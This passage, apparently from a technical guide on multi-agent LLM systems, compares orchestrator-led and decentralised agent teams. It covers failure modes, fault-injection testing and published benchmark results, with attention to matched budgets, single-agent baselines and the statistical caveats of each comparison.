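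Huang and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They tested two systems on programming problems, and the systems scored 25.3% and 22.0% when the agent assigning the work was faulty, compared with 29.3% and 26.8% when an agent carrying it out was faulty. The differences are about seven or eight problems out of 164, so the support is modest.

If an orchestrator makes a wrong plan, a standby that uses the same model and reads the same ledger will probably continue with it. It's more useful to give each worker the original request and let it object to instructions that don't match. The final check should also compare the result with the request instead of the orchestrator's plan.

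### Hidden single points in decentralised systems

A system without an orchestrator can still depend on one component. If every agent claims work from the same board, a failure of the board stops all new claims. A central verifier or a program that merges all the code can also be a single point of failure. A board is easier to protect than an orchestrator, because ordinary databases can keep synchronised copies of it.

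The model is another shared dependency. Suppose each agent's own software works 99% of the time and the service that runs the model works 99.5% of the time. One agent is available 0.99 × 0.995 = 98.5% of the time. With a second copy whose software fails independently, at least one agent is available about 99.5% of the time, but more copies can't raise availability above 99.5% because they all need the same service.

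A shared model can also fail while it is running. Reid and colleagues call it *monoculture collapse* when many similar agents fail on the same input. If three agents are each right 80% of the time, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time when their errors are independent, but only 80% of the time when they always make the same errors.

Anthropic found that such agents can behave very similarly. In an early version of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another test, agents shared a job queue with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They all began sending requests up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system accepted only 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

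Having a different model check the work reduces shared errors, though models from different companies may still make some of the same mistakes. A limit on each agent's requests would have contained the flood of requests.

### Tracing a fault to its cause

An orchestrator makes failures easier to trace because it keeps assignments, instructions and results in one place. If the proof covers the wrong method, the firm can check whether the orchestrator sent the wrong instruction or the mathematics agent ignored the right one. The orchestrator's log may hold only the workers' short reports, so the firm should also keep the full material behind them.

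When agents forward tasks, the evidence is spread across their separate logs. Each task should keep the same identifier when agents forward or split it, so that the firm can put the records in order. A shared board records who wrote each entry, but unless the software also records who read it, the firm can't tell whether the mathematics agent saw the coding agent's new version.

In *Know the Shape, Find the Fault*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide indirect evidence of these differences. They ran four designs in the same software and used a language model to identify each run's design from its logs. The model was right for 89.2% of central runs, 72.5% of decentralised runs and 56.9% of runs with a shared message pool. These accuracy figures measure how clearly the logs show the structure, rather than how often someone can find a fault.

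Researchers call the search for the agent and step responsible for a failure *failure attribution*. Some methods use a language model to read the log. Others use *counterfactual replay*, which corrects a suspected step and runs the task again from there. If the task then succeeds, that step probably contributed to the failure. The firm would need saved state to restart partway through the task. It would also need to repeat the replay several times, since a single success might be luck.

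Automatic diagnosis is still unreliable. Liu and colleagues asked models to identify which of Cemri and colleagues' 14 failure types appeared in 851 runs. They scored the answers with macro-F1, which balances missed failures against false alarms, weights every type equally, and has a maximum of 1. Information about the team's structure raised a small model's score from 0.173 to 0.350 and a larger model's from 0.372 to 0.399. A builder can use such a diagnosis to decide where to look first, but it isn't reliable enough to justify rewriting the system.

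The same runs suggest that designs tend to fail differently. Central designs had more problems with checking, pipelines lost or ignored more information, and agents with a shared pool drifted further from the requirements. But the comparison used only one software framework for each design, so the frameworks themselves may explain the pattern. It also didn't include agents that routed tasks among themselves.

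### How to run a fault-injection test

In a fault-injection test, the tester breaks one part on purpose and measures what follows. The firm should use copies of its systems, so that a confused agent can't email a real supplier. It could begin with these faults:

| What to break | When | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the coding agent | Halfway through the program | Time until another agent takes over, and minutes of work lost |
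| Stop the orchestrator or the shared board | While the program and proof are in progress | Number of tasks that stop, and any actions repeated after restart |
| Delay the research agent by ten minutes | Before it reports its method | Extra total time divided by the delay |
| Remove the assumptions from the research report | Before other agents read it | Whether any agent notices, and how much work depends on the report by then |
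| Have two agents change related files | Just before merging | Lost changes and failures in the combined tests |
| Replace the request with a misreading of it | Before the work is divided | Whether a worker or the final check catches the mistake |
| Disconnect the model service | During normal work | Which agents stop, and whether they resume correctly |

Tests could also cover four handoff faults based on *AgentAsk*, a system described in *Beyond Individual Intelligence*: missing data, references that change meaning, corrupted content and a recipient without the necessary skill.

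The test itself has six steps:

1. **Run both designs without faults.** Repeat each task several times to learn how much its time, cost and result normally vary.
2. **Break one thing at a time.** Match the designs as in a load test, and use the same faults for both. An orchestrator has no exact equivalent in a decentralised system, so compare its failure with that of whichever component the most tasks depend on.
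3. **Change the timing.** In one set of website-administration runs from Zhou and colleagues, agents lost a page of data while still using the site. In 82 of 110 runs they later received another page, and 74 of those succeeded. The other 28 all failed. When the loss came at the final handoff, all 110 failed.
4. **Confirm that the fault happened.** A run may end before it reaches the planned moment. This happened in 318 of the 16,200 runs in which Zhou and colleagues scheduled a fault for their main experiment, and counting such runs would misstate the fault's effect.
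5. **Break the recovery system too.** Stop the standby orchestrator, the component that replaces agents or the program that reopens expired claims. Then try two faults together, such as a crash during a merge.
6. **Weight the results by how often each fault occurs.** Suppose the orchestrator crashes once a month and stops five tasks, while the decentralised version has a conflict every week that spoils two. The conflicts cost the firm about eight tasks a month, so the orchestrator does less damage even though each crash is worse.

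## Comparing the two designs on benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with results that can be checked by a program or against a marking guide. Builders use benchmarks to compare the quality of work from orchestrators, decentralised teams and single agents. Published comparisons disagree widely, often because one design was given more computation or the single agent used for comparison was weak.

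Suppose the firm has 100 past tasks with checkable results and wants to compare its orchestrator, a shared task board, and one agent working alone.

### Start with a strong single agent

The *single-agent baseline* is the score one agent gets doing each task alone, with the same model, tools and budget as the teams. Without it, the firm might learn that the task board beats the orchestrator but not notice that both do worse than one agent.

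The single-agent baseline needs every tool the team has. If only the team has a proof checker, that tool alone may explain a higher team score. But an agent with too many tools often picks the wrong one, so the baseline also has to be well built.

Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) covers when to fold subagents back into the main agent. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German news article about this advice, describes the agent that Anthropic recommends. It loads written instructions, called skills, only when needed and searches for its tools. In Anthropic's customer projects, such an agent often did better than either a team of subagents or one agent with an enormous prompt, and it usually cost less. In one customer's measurements, it was about twice as fast as the customer's earlier multi-agent system.

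The customers are unnamed. Cornelißen describes typical problems with subagents in large organisations, where departments build overlapping subagents and test only their own parts, so nobody measures the overall result. A carefully planned team of subagents might trail a single agent by less. But the firm's baseline should still be the kind of agent Anthropic recommends, because beating an agent whose prompt is crowded proves little.

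### Match the budget

In a *matched-budget* test, every design gets the same total computation, usually counted in tokens or steps. If a single agent has to stop after 10 steps while three workers take 10 each, the team gets three times as many steps to find the answer. To match the budgets, the tester could allow the single agent 30 steps, or let it attempt the task three times and keep the version that passes the most tests. The orchestrator's steps count towards the team's total.

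Two designs with the same limits may still use different numbers of tokens, since an agent allowed 30 steps might stop after seven. The firm should therefore record the tokens each design actually uses, and repeat the comparison at two or three limits to see whether the team still leads.

All the designs should also receive the same description of each task. Their coordination instructions have to differ, since only a task board needs rules for claiming tasks. The firm should put equal effort into improving each design's instructions, using practice tasks that it leaves out of the final comparison.

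### Use enough tasks and repeats

With 100 tasks, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The margin is about 22 points with 20 tasks and about 5 with 400.

Giving every design the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because only the tasks on which two designs differ affect the result. If the orchestrator solves 12 tasks that the single agent fails, and fails 5 that the single agent solves, it leads by 7 tasks. The margin of error is about 2 × √(12 + 5) ≈ 8 tasks, so the lead could be due to chance.

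The firm should also run each task at least three times, but it still needs a variety of tasks. Running 20 tasks ten times each gives a precise score for those 20 tasks, but little evidence of how the design would do on others.

### Report success with cost and latency

Suppose the single agent solves 50 of the 100 tasks at $1 per attempt, and the orchestrator's team solves 60 at $3 per attempt. The cost per solved task is $100/50 = $2 for the single agent and $300/60 = $5 for the team. The cost of each additional solved task is a more useful figure. The team solves ten more tasks for an extra $200, or $20 each. Paying $20 is worthwhile to find a serious security flaw, but not to fix a spelling mistake on a web page.

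A benchmark should report at least two figures for *latency*, the time from a task's arrival to its answer. The median shows a typical wait, and the time within which 95% of tasks finish shows how long the slow ones take.

### How much the software framework matters

Developers often build agent systems with a framework, ready-made software that passes messages, stores memory and controls which agent runs next. *Understanding Multi-Agent LLM Frameworks* (Orogat, Rostam and Mansour, 2026) presents MAFBench, a set of tests that keeps the model and task fixed while changing the framework or one of its features.

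In the simplest test, GPT-4o-mini received the question "What is 2+2?" 50 times through each of seven frameworks, and also directly. The fastest framework took 1.3 times as long as a direct call, and the slowest, Concordia, took 117 times as long. Concordia simulates groups of agents in a shared world and writes an account of what happens there. The other six added far less delay, so a 100-fold difference is not typical of the frameworks a firm would choose for its work.

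Frameworks can also change accuracy. The model GPT-OSS-20B solved 80% of 100 mathematics problems without a planning stage and 76% when it first wrote a plan in its own words. When it had to write the plan in the format that the CrewAI framework requires, it solved 48%. The framework couldn't use a plan that broke the format, even if the reasoning was correct. If the firm built its orchestrator in one framework and its task board in another, it could mistake a formatting problem for a weakness of central planning.

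Orogat and colleagues also tested groups of 4 to 100 agents on coordination puzzles, changing only which agents could exchange messages. No network was best on every puzzle. When 100 agents had to agree on one value, an all-to-all group succeeded in three rounds while sparser networks failed. But when agents had to pair up with a neighbour, the all-to-all group scored 0.42 and two of the sparser networks scored 0.68.

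The all-to-all group also represented a central design in which one component relays every message. A builder who read only the labels could conclude that an orchestrator is good at reaching agreement, even though no agent was in charge of the group.

### The largest controlled comparison

The most widely quoted comparison, by Kim and colleagues, covers five designs: a single agent and the four topologies described at the start (independent, central, decentralised and hybrid). They tested each design with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four benchmarks, and with eight models on two more. This gives (9 × 4 + 8 × 2) × 5 = 260 configurations, each a combination of model, benchmark and design.

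The independent, central and decentralised teams each had three agents. The central team also had an orchestrator, which could assign and review work for up to five rounds. The decentralised team debated for three rounds, so the results below for "decentralised" teams are about debate rather than agents routing tasks.

The six benchmarks cover very different work:

- **Finance Agent.** Questions for a junior financial analyst, such as calculating a measure from company filings.
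- **BrowseComp-Plus.** Questions that require evidence from several web documents.
- **WorkBench.** Office tasks such as managing email and calendars, with 16 tools.
- **PlanCraft.** Making items in Minecraft from the materials available.
- **SWE-bench Verified.** Repairs to real software.
- **Terminal-Bench.** Tasks on a computer's command line.

The table gives the average success rate over all models, with the change relative to the single agent in brackets.

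| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Central | Decentralised (debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 50 | 0.349 | 0.631 (+80.8%) | 0.609 (+74.5%) |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 100 | 0.318 | 0.319 (+0.2%) | 0.347 (+9.2%) |
| WorkBench | 100 | 0.629 | 0.621 (−1.2%) | 0.664 (+5.6%) |
| PlanCraft | 100 | 0.568 | 0.282 (−50.3%) | 0.332 (−41.5%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 20 | 0.522 | 0.506 (−3.1%) | 0.494 (−5.4%) |
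| Terminal-Bench | 20 | 0.344 | 0.278 (−19.2%) | 0.322 (−6.5%) |

Relative changes can make small differences look large. The 9.2% gain on BrowseComp-Plus is about three more correct answers per 100 questions, while the 80.8% gain on Finance Agent is about 28 more.

The type of task mattered far more than the choice between an orchestrator and a debate. Both teams did much better than a single agent on finance and much worse on planning. The two teams never differed by more than five percentage points.

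The published overall success rates were 0.466 for the single agent, 0.463 for the central team and 0.477 for the decentralised team. These differ slightly from the equally weighted averages of the six benchmark results, which are 0.455, 0.440 and 0.461. Either set of figures gives a builder who knows nothing about the task little reason to expect a better answer from a team than from a single agent.

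### Why finance gained and planning lost

Kim and colleagues examined traces, the step-by-step records of what agents did. In PlanCraft, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a diorite wall, move the stone into place and make the wall.

A centrally coordinated team split the same task among three agents. One looked up the recipe, one checked the available materials, and one made the wall. The first two subtasks were unnecessary because the lookup was instant and every agent could already see the materials. The team spent its effort exchanging messages about work that one agent could have finished almost immediately.

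In the finance example, a single agent worked through news and company filings one search at a time and covered too little. In the central team, one agent covered regulation and news, another covered company filings, and a third covered the effects on operations. The orchestrator combined their findings. None had to wait for the others, so each could search its own area more thoroughly.

The firm's supplier research resembles the finance task, while its login repair is closer to the planning task. Splitting the repair into "find the file", "read the error" and "change the line" would give every agent except the last almost nothing useful to do.

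Much of the finance gain came without coordination. Independent agents improved on the single agent by 57%, although a final step merged their answers without comparing them. They gained about 20 correct answers per 100 questions over the single agent, compared with 28 for the central team. Having several agents search seems to have mattered more than having an orchestrator direct them.

Elsewhere, independent agents scored 35% below the single agent on BrowseComp-Plus and 70% below it on PlanCraft. Running several searches helps when each can add something useful to a report, but not when only one answer is correct, because this design merges the agents' answers without checking which is right.

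### Overhead, efficiency and error amplification

*Coordination overhead* is the extra work a team does compared with a single agent. Kim and colleagues measure it in turns, where one turn is one exchange of reasoning and response:

overhead = (team turns − single-agent turns) / single-agent turns

The central team averaged 27.7 turns and the single agent 7.2, so the overhead was 20.5/7.2 = 285%. Efficiency divides success by the relative number of turns:

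efficiency = success rate / (team turns / single-agent turns)

The central team's success rate divided by its number of turns relative to the single agent's is 0.463/(27.7/7.2) = 0.120. The team succeeded about as often as the single agent but needed almost four times as many turns.

There are also two measures of *error amplification*. The task-level factor compares how often the designs fail:

task-level factor = (1 − team success rate) / (1 − single-agent success rate)

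A factor of 1.2 means the team fails 20% more often. The trace-level factor instead uses the tokens in the traces to estimate how much extra computation coordination failures cause.

| Measure | Single | Independent | Decentralised | Central | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 7.2 | 11.4 | 26.1 | 27.7 | 44.3 |
| Overhead | 0% | 58% | 263% | 285% | 515% |
| Efficiency | 0.466 | 0.234 | 0.132 | 0.120 | 0.074 |
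| Trace-level error factor | 1.0 | 17.2 | 7.8 | 4.4 | 5.1 |
| Task-level error factor, from average success | 1.00 | 1.18 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 1.03 |

The trace-level factor is 4.4 for the central system and 7.8 for the decentralised system, in which agents debate. The factor of 17.2 is for independent agents, which never communicate, though it is easily mistaken for the decentralised figure.

The single agent failed 53.4% of tasks, so those teams could not have failed even twice as many, and the 17.2 cannot be a ratio of failed tasks. Kim and colleagues put the task-level factors at about 1.1 to 1.3, and their average success rates imply slightly lower values, as the last row shows. The central and debating teams therefore failed about as many tasks as a single agent.

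The trace-level factor also did little to predict success. Its direct effect was too small to distinguish from zero once the analysis included the other measures. The task-level factor is the better choice for builders who want reliable answers.

The types of error also suggest that review by an orchestrator or by other agents catches omissions. Agents left out facts they needed in 24.1% of cases when they worked independently, 11.2% when they debated and 8.3% when an orchestrator combined their work. But adding direct messages to an orchestrator can create new misunderstandings. Coordination failures, such as two agents misunderstanding who had which job, occurred in 1.8% of cases with an orchestrator, 3.2% with debate and 12.4% in the hybrid.

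### Were the budgets really equal?

Kim and colleagues report that they matched the total number of steps and reasoning tokens across the designs, but some of their other figures conflict with this. Their settings allowed a single agent up to 10 steps. Three workers with three steps each per round could take 45 steps over five rounds, and three debaters with the same allowance could take 27 over three rounds.

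The figures for success per thousand tokens support the same conclusion. The single agent and the central team succeeded about equally often, but the single agent had 67.7 successes for a given number of tokens and the central team had 21.5. That would mean the central team used about three times as many tokens.

If the teams did have more computation, the case for using a team by default is even weaker, because they gained almost nothing on average from the extra computation. Their loss on PlanCraft is also more convincing, since a shortage of steps is less likely to explain it. The finance result is harder to interpret, because a single agent with 30 or 40 steps might have searched more widely and closed some of the gap.

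### Do teams stop helping above a 45% baseline?

Teams of agents have less room to improve on a single agent that already succeeds most of the time, but coordination still adds overhead. Kim and colleagues estimate that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks.

The estimate comes from a regression, an equation fitted to all 260 configurations that predicts success from factors such as the model's ability, the number of tools and the single-agent score. In this equation, the benefit of adding agents depends on:

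0.040 − 0.236x

Here x is the single-agent score, measured in standard deviations from the average. The expression reaches zero at x = 0.040/0.236 = 0.17, which the researchers convert to a score of about 45%. But the 0.040 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.074 to 0.155, so the true threshold could be much higher or lower.

The 260 configurations also provide much less evidence than 260 independent results would, because results from the same benchmark tend to be similar. When the researchers accounted for this, the −0.236 estimate was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.105).

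They still call the ceiling their most robust finding because the effect of the single-agent score by itself remained significant, but that effect shows only that every design does better on tasks that are easier for a single agent. A related effect also remained, in which designs with high trace-level error factors lost more when the single-agent score was high. This offers some support for diminishing returns, but not for a precise limit of 45%.

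The researchers then checked the rule on the two software benchmarks and report that it matched 94% of the 16 cases. Their per-model results give that figure, 15 out of 16, if the single agent is compared with the best of the four team designs. Each score is based on only 20 tasks, so the best of four teams will often beat a single agent by luck. On Terminal-Bench, six of the models they counted scored below 45% alone. Adding an orchestrator helped two of them, hurt two and made no difference to two.

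Newer systems have improved on much higher baselines. Two DeLM agents beat a single agent that solved more than 80% of long Terminal-Bench tasks. Deng and colleagues' orchestrator beat a single agent that answered more than 70% of difficult web questions, though the orchestrator may have used more computation.

A high single-agent score is still a good reason for caution. If one agent already solves 90 of the firm's 100 tasks, even a perfect team can solve only ten more. The firm should treat the 45% figure as a reason to test a team carefully rather than reject it.

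### How well the results predict other cases

The regression picked the best design for 87% of the configurations left out of the fitting, compared with 20% for a random choice among five designs. These configurations came from benchmarks that were also represented in the fitting data. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the regression has limited ability to predict success rates on a benchmark left out entirely.

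The measures of coordination added little. With only the model's ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, the equation explained about 36% of the variation in success. The full version, with overhead, efficiency and error amplification, explained about 37%. One reason may be that the researchers used a single value of each measure for each team design across all benchmarks, so the equation couldn't account for a debate wasting more turns on one type of task than on another.

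The finding that teams do worse when a task has many tools needs caution. The six benchmarks provide only six different numbers of tools, and the effect lost statistical significance once the analysis accounted for similarities among results from the same benchmark. Debate also did better than a single agent on WorkBench, which had the most tools.

The regression was less accurate on three models from outside the study. It predicted that the hybrid would be the best design for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus, with a success rate of 56%. The hybrid scored 39–44%, and either the central or the debating team did better for each model.

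The software results on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench need particular care because each model attempted only 20 tasks with each design, and the margin of error was typically about 20 percentage points. Averages over eight models are steadier, but they may still depend on the choice of tasks because all the models attempted the same 20.

All the models date from 2025 or earlier. Later ones can handle longer tasks and may coordinate better, so the exact gains and losses are probably out of date. The explanation for the finance and planning results is likely to remain true for longer, because having three agents look up the same recipe doesn't help, however good the model is.

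### Which agent should get the strongest model?

A comparison can also change when agents within a team use different models. Kim and colleagues tested mixed-model teams on BrowseComp-Plus. Their seven centrally orchestrated mixed teams averaged 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model.

The stronger model's role made a smaller difference. A team with GPT-5 as the orchestrator and GPT-5 nano as the workers scored 19%, compared with 21% when the roles were reversed. Equivalent pairs of Claude and Gemini models also each scored five points higher with the stronger model as the workers. Each difference could be due to chance, but all three are in the same direction.

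Cursor's SQLite project succeeded with the opposite arrangement, using a stronger model to plan and a cheaper one to do the work. The better choice may depend on whether planning or doing the work is harder. In web research, for example, the orchestrator has nothing to combine if a worker misses the key document. The firm should compare the two designs with one model in every role before it tries mixing models.

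### Teams against repeated attempts by one model

*The Illusion of Multi-Agent Advantage* (Jwalapuram, Lin and colleagues, 2026) used a tougher baseline, in which one model answers each question five times and the most common answer is used. This adds computation without dividing the work, so it helps separate the effects of the two.

They compared it with six systems that design a team automatically, for example by letting a model write and test different arrangements of agents. All six use central coordination, and none of the tests includes decentralised routing. The table shows the results with GPT-5, including the cost of the whole test:

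| Benchmark | One attempt | Five attempts and a vote | Best of six automatic systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 87.1%, $7 | 87.4%, $46 | 87.0%, $39 |
| HLE-Maths (advanced mathematics) | 29.9%, $34 | 33.9%, $116 | 38.2%, $1,288 |
| SWE-bench Lite (software repairs) | 43.9%, $15 | 57.1%, $286 | 56.0%, $227 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research) | 83.3%, $13 | 83.9%, $67 | 81.6%, $126 |
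| SMFR (share trading) | 48.5%, $147 | 57.0%, $478 | 63.0%, $910 |

Even the best automatic system did worse than a simple vote on three of the five benchmarks. Choosing the best of six after seeing the results also overstates how well the teams would perform in practice, because a builder would have to choose one in advance.

On BrowseComp-Plus, the vote raised accuracy by less than one percentage point and cost five times as much as a single attempt. The firm should therefore test a single attempt as well as a vote.

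Advanced mathematics was an exception, as five of the six systems beat the vote with GPT-5. The most expensive cost 11 times as much as voting, but another, MAS-Orchestra, scored 37.6% and cost $147, only 27% more than the vote. The costs include the search for a good design, which some systems carry out before they answer any questions. A firm could spread that cost over thousands of similar tasks.

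Many of the automatic teams did little that voting couldn't do. In DyLAN, which assigns agents different expert roles, the agents agreed immediately in more than 90% of cases with GPT-5. In a separate test, giving every agent the same general role produced slightly better results than giving them expert roles. Another system, AFlow, produced 14 designs, half of which just repeated one prompt three times and combined the answers.

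### When a well-designed team won

SMFR, which Peng and colleagues' Degrees of Freedom also used, suits a team much better. Each task gives 30 days of share prices and the trades of two to six investors. The question is which investor could have reached a profit target first, or last. The calculations for one investor don't depend on those for another.

Jwalapuram and colleagues designed a team by hand for these tasks. One agent reads the question and lists the investors and the target. For each investor, a second agent finds the relevant prices and trades, and a third does the calculations. An ordinary program runs the investors' calculations in parallel and picks the winner.

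With GPT-5, this team scored 96.5%, compared with 57.0% for the vote, and cost 16% more. With GPT-OSS-120B, it raised accuracy from 26.1% to 36.1% at about a third of the cost. With the older GPT-4o, it made almost no difference because the agents still made mistakes in finding and calculating the figures.

The result shows how much a suitable division of work can achieve, even from a baseline above 45%, but not that the work needed several agents. The researchers knew the exact form of every question, and they moved the final comparison into a program that can't make arithmetic mistakes. The fairest additional baseline would be one agent with the same program and list of steps, which might have done nearly as well.

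This is a reason for the firm to design a workflow around the tasks it receives often. An automatic designer did worse than someone who understood the structure of the work.

### Why scores from different studies don't compare

In tests by Jwalapuram and colleagues, GPT-5 answered 83.3% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions in one attempt. The newer GPT-5.2, working alone, answered only 45% in tests by Kim and colleagues. The two groups used different selections of questions, but a gap this large suggests that other parts of the set-up also differed, such as how the model received the documents.

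An orchestrator's score from one study therefore can't be compared with a task board's score from another, even if the benchmark has the same name. The scores are comparable only if both designs were tested in the same set-up.

### What these benchmarks leave out

All these benchmarks give a team one task while every agent is free. Real tasks arrive in a stream, as in the DEALS experiments, and agents build up backlogs. A design that scores slightly lower on a benchmark can be more useful when agents have backlogs.

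Suppose the orchestrator's team solves 62% of the firm's test tasks and the task board's team solves 60%, so the ordinary benchmark ranks the orchestrator's team higher. Suppose also that in an hour when 60 tasks arrive, the orchestrator's team finishes 45 before their deadlines and the task board's team finishes 55. If their success rates stay the same, the orchestrator's team delivers about 28 correct results on time and the task board's team delivers 33, so the task board is the better design for that hour.

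The standard scores also don't show what happens when an agent crashes or a message disappears. Two designs with the same success rate could recover very differently, so the firm should reuse its 100 tasks in the load and fault tests.

The benchmarks also rarely measure routing itself. In most of the configurations above, every agent in a team used the same model and tools, so it hardly mattered which agent received a task. To test routing, the firm should let each of its five agents attempt every task alone. Suppose the best agent solves 70 tasks, and 80 tasks are solved by at least one of the five. A perfect router that sends each whole task to one agent would score 80. If the orchestrator and the task board may only choose an agent for each task, and the orchestrator scores 72 and the board 76, the orchestrator has gained two of the ten possible extra successes and the board six.
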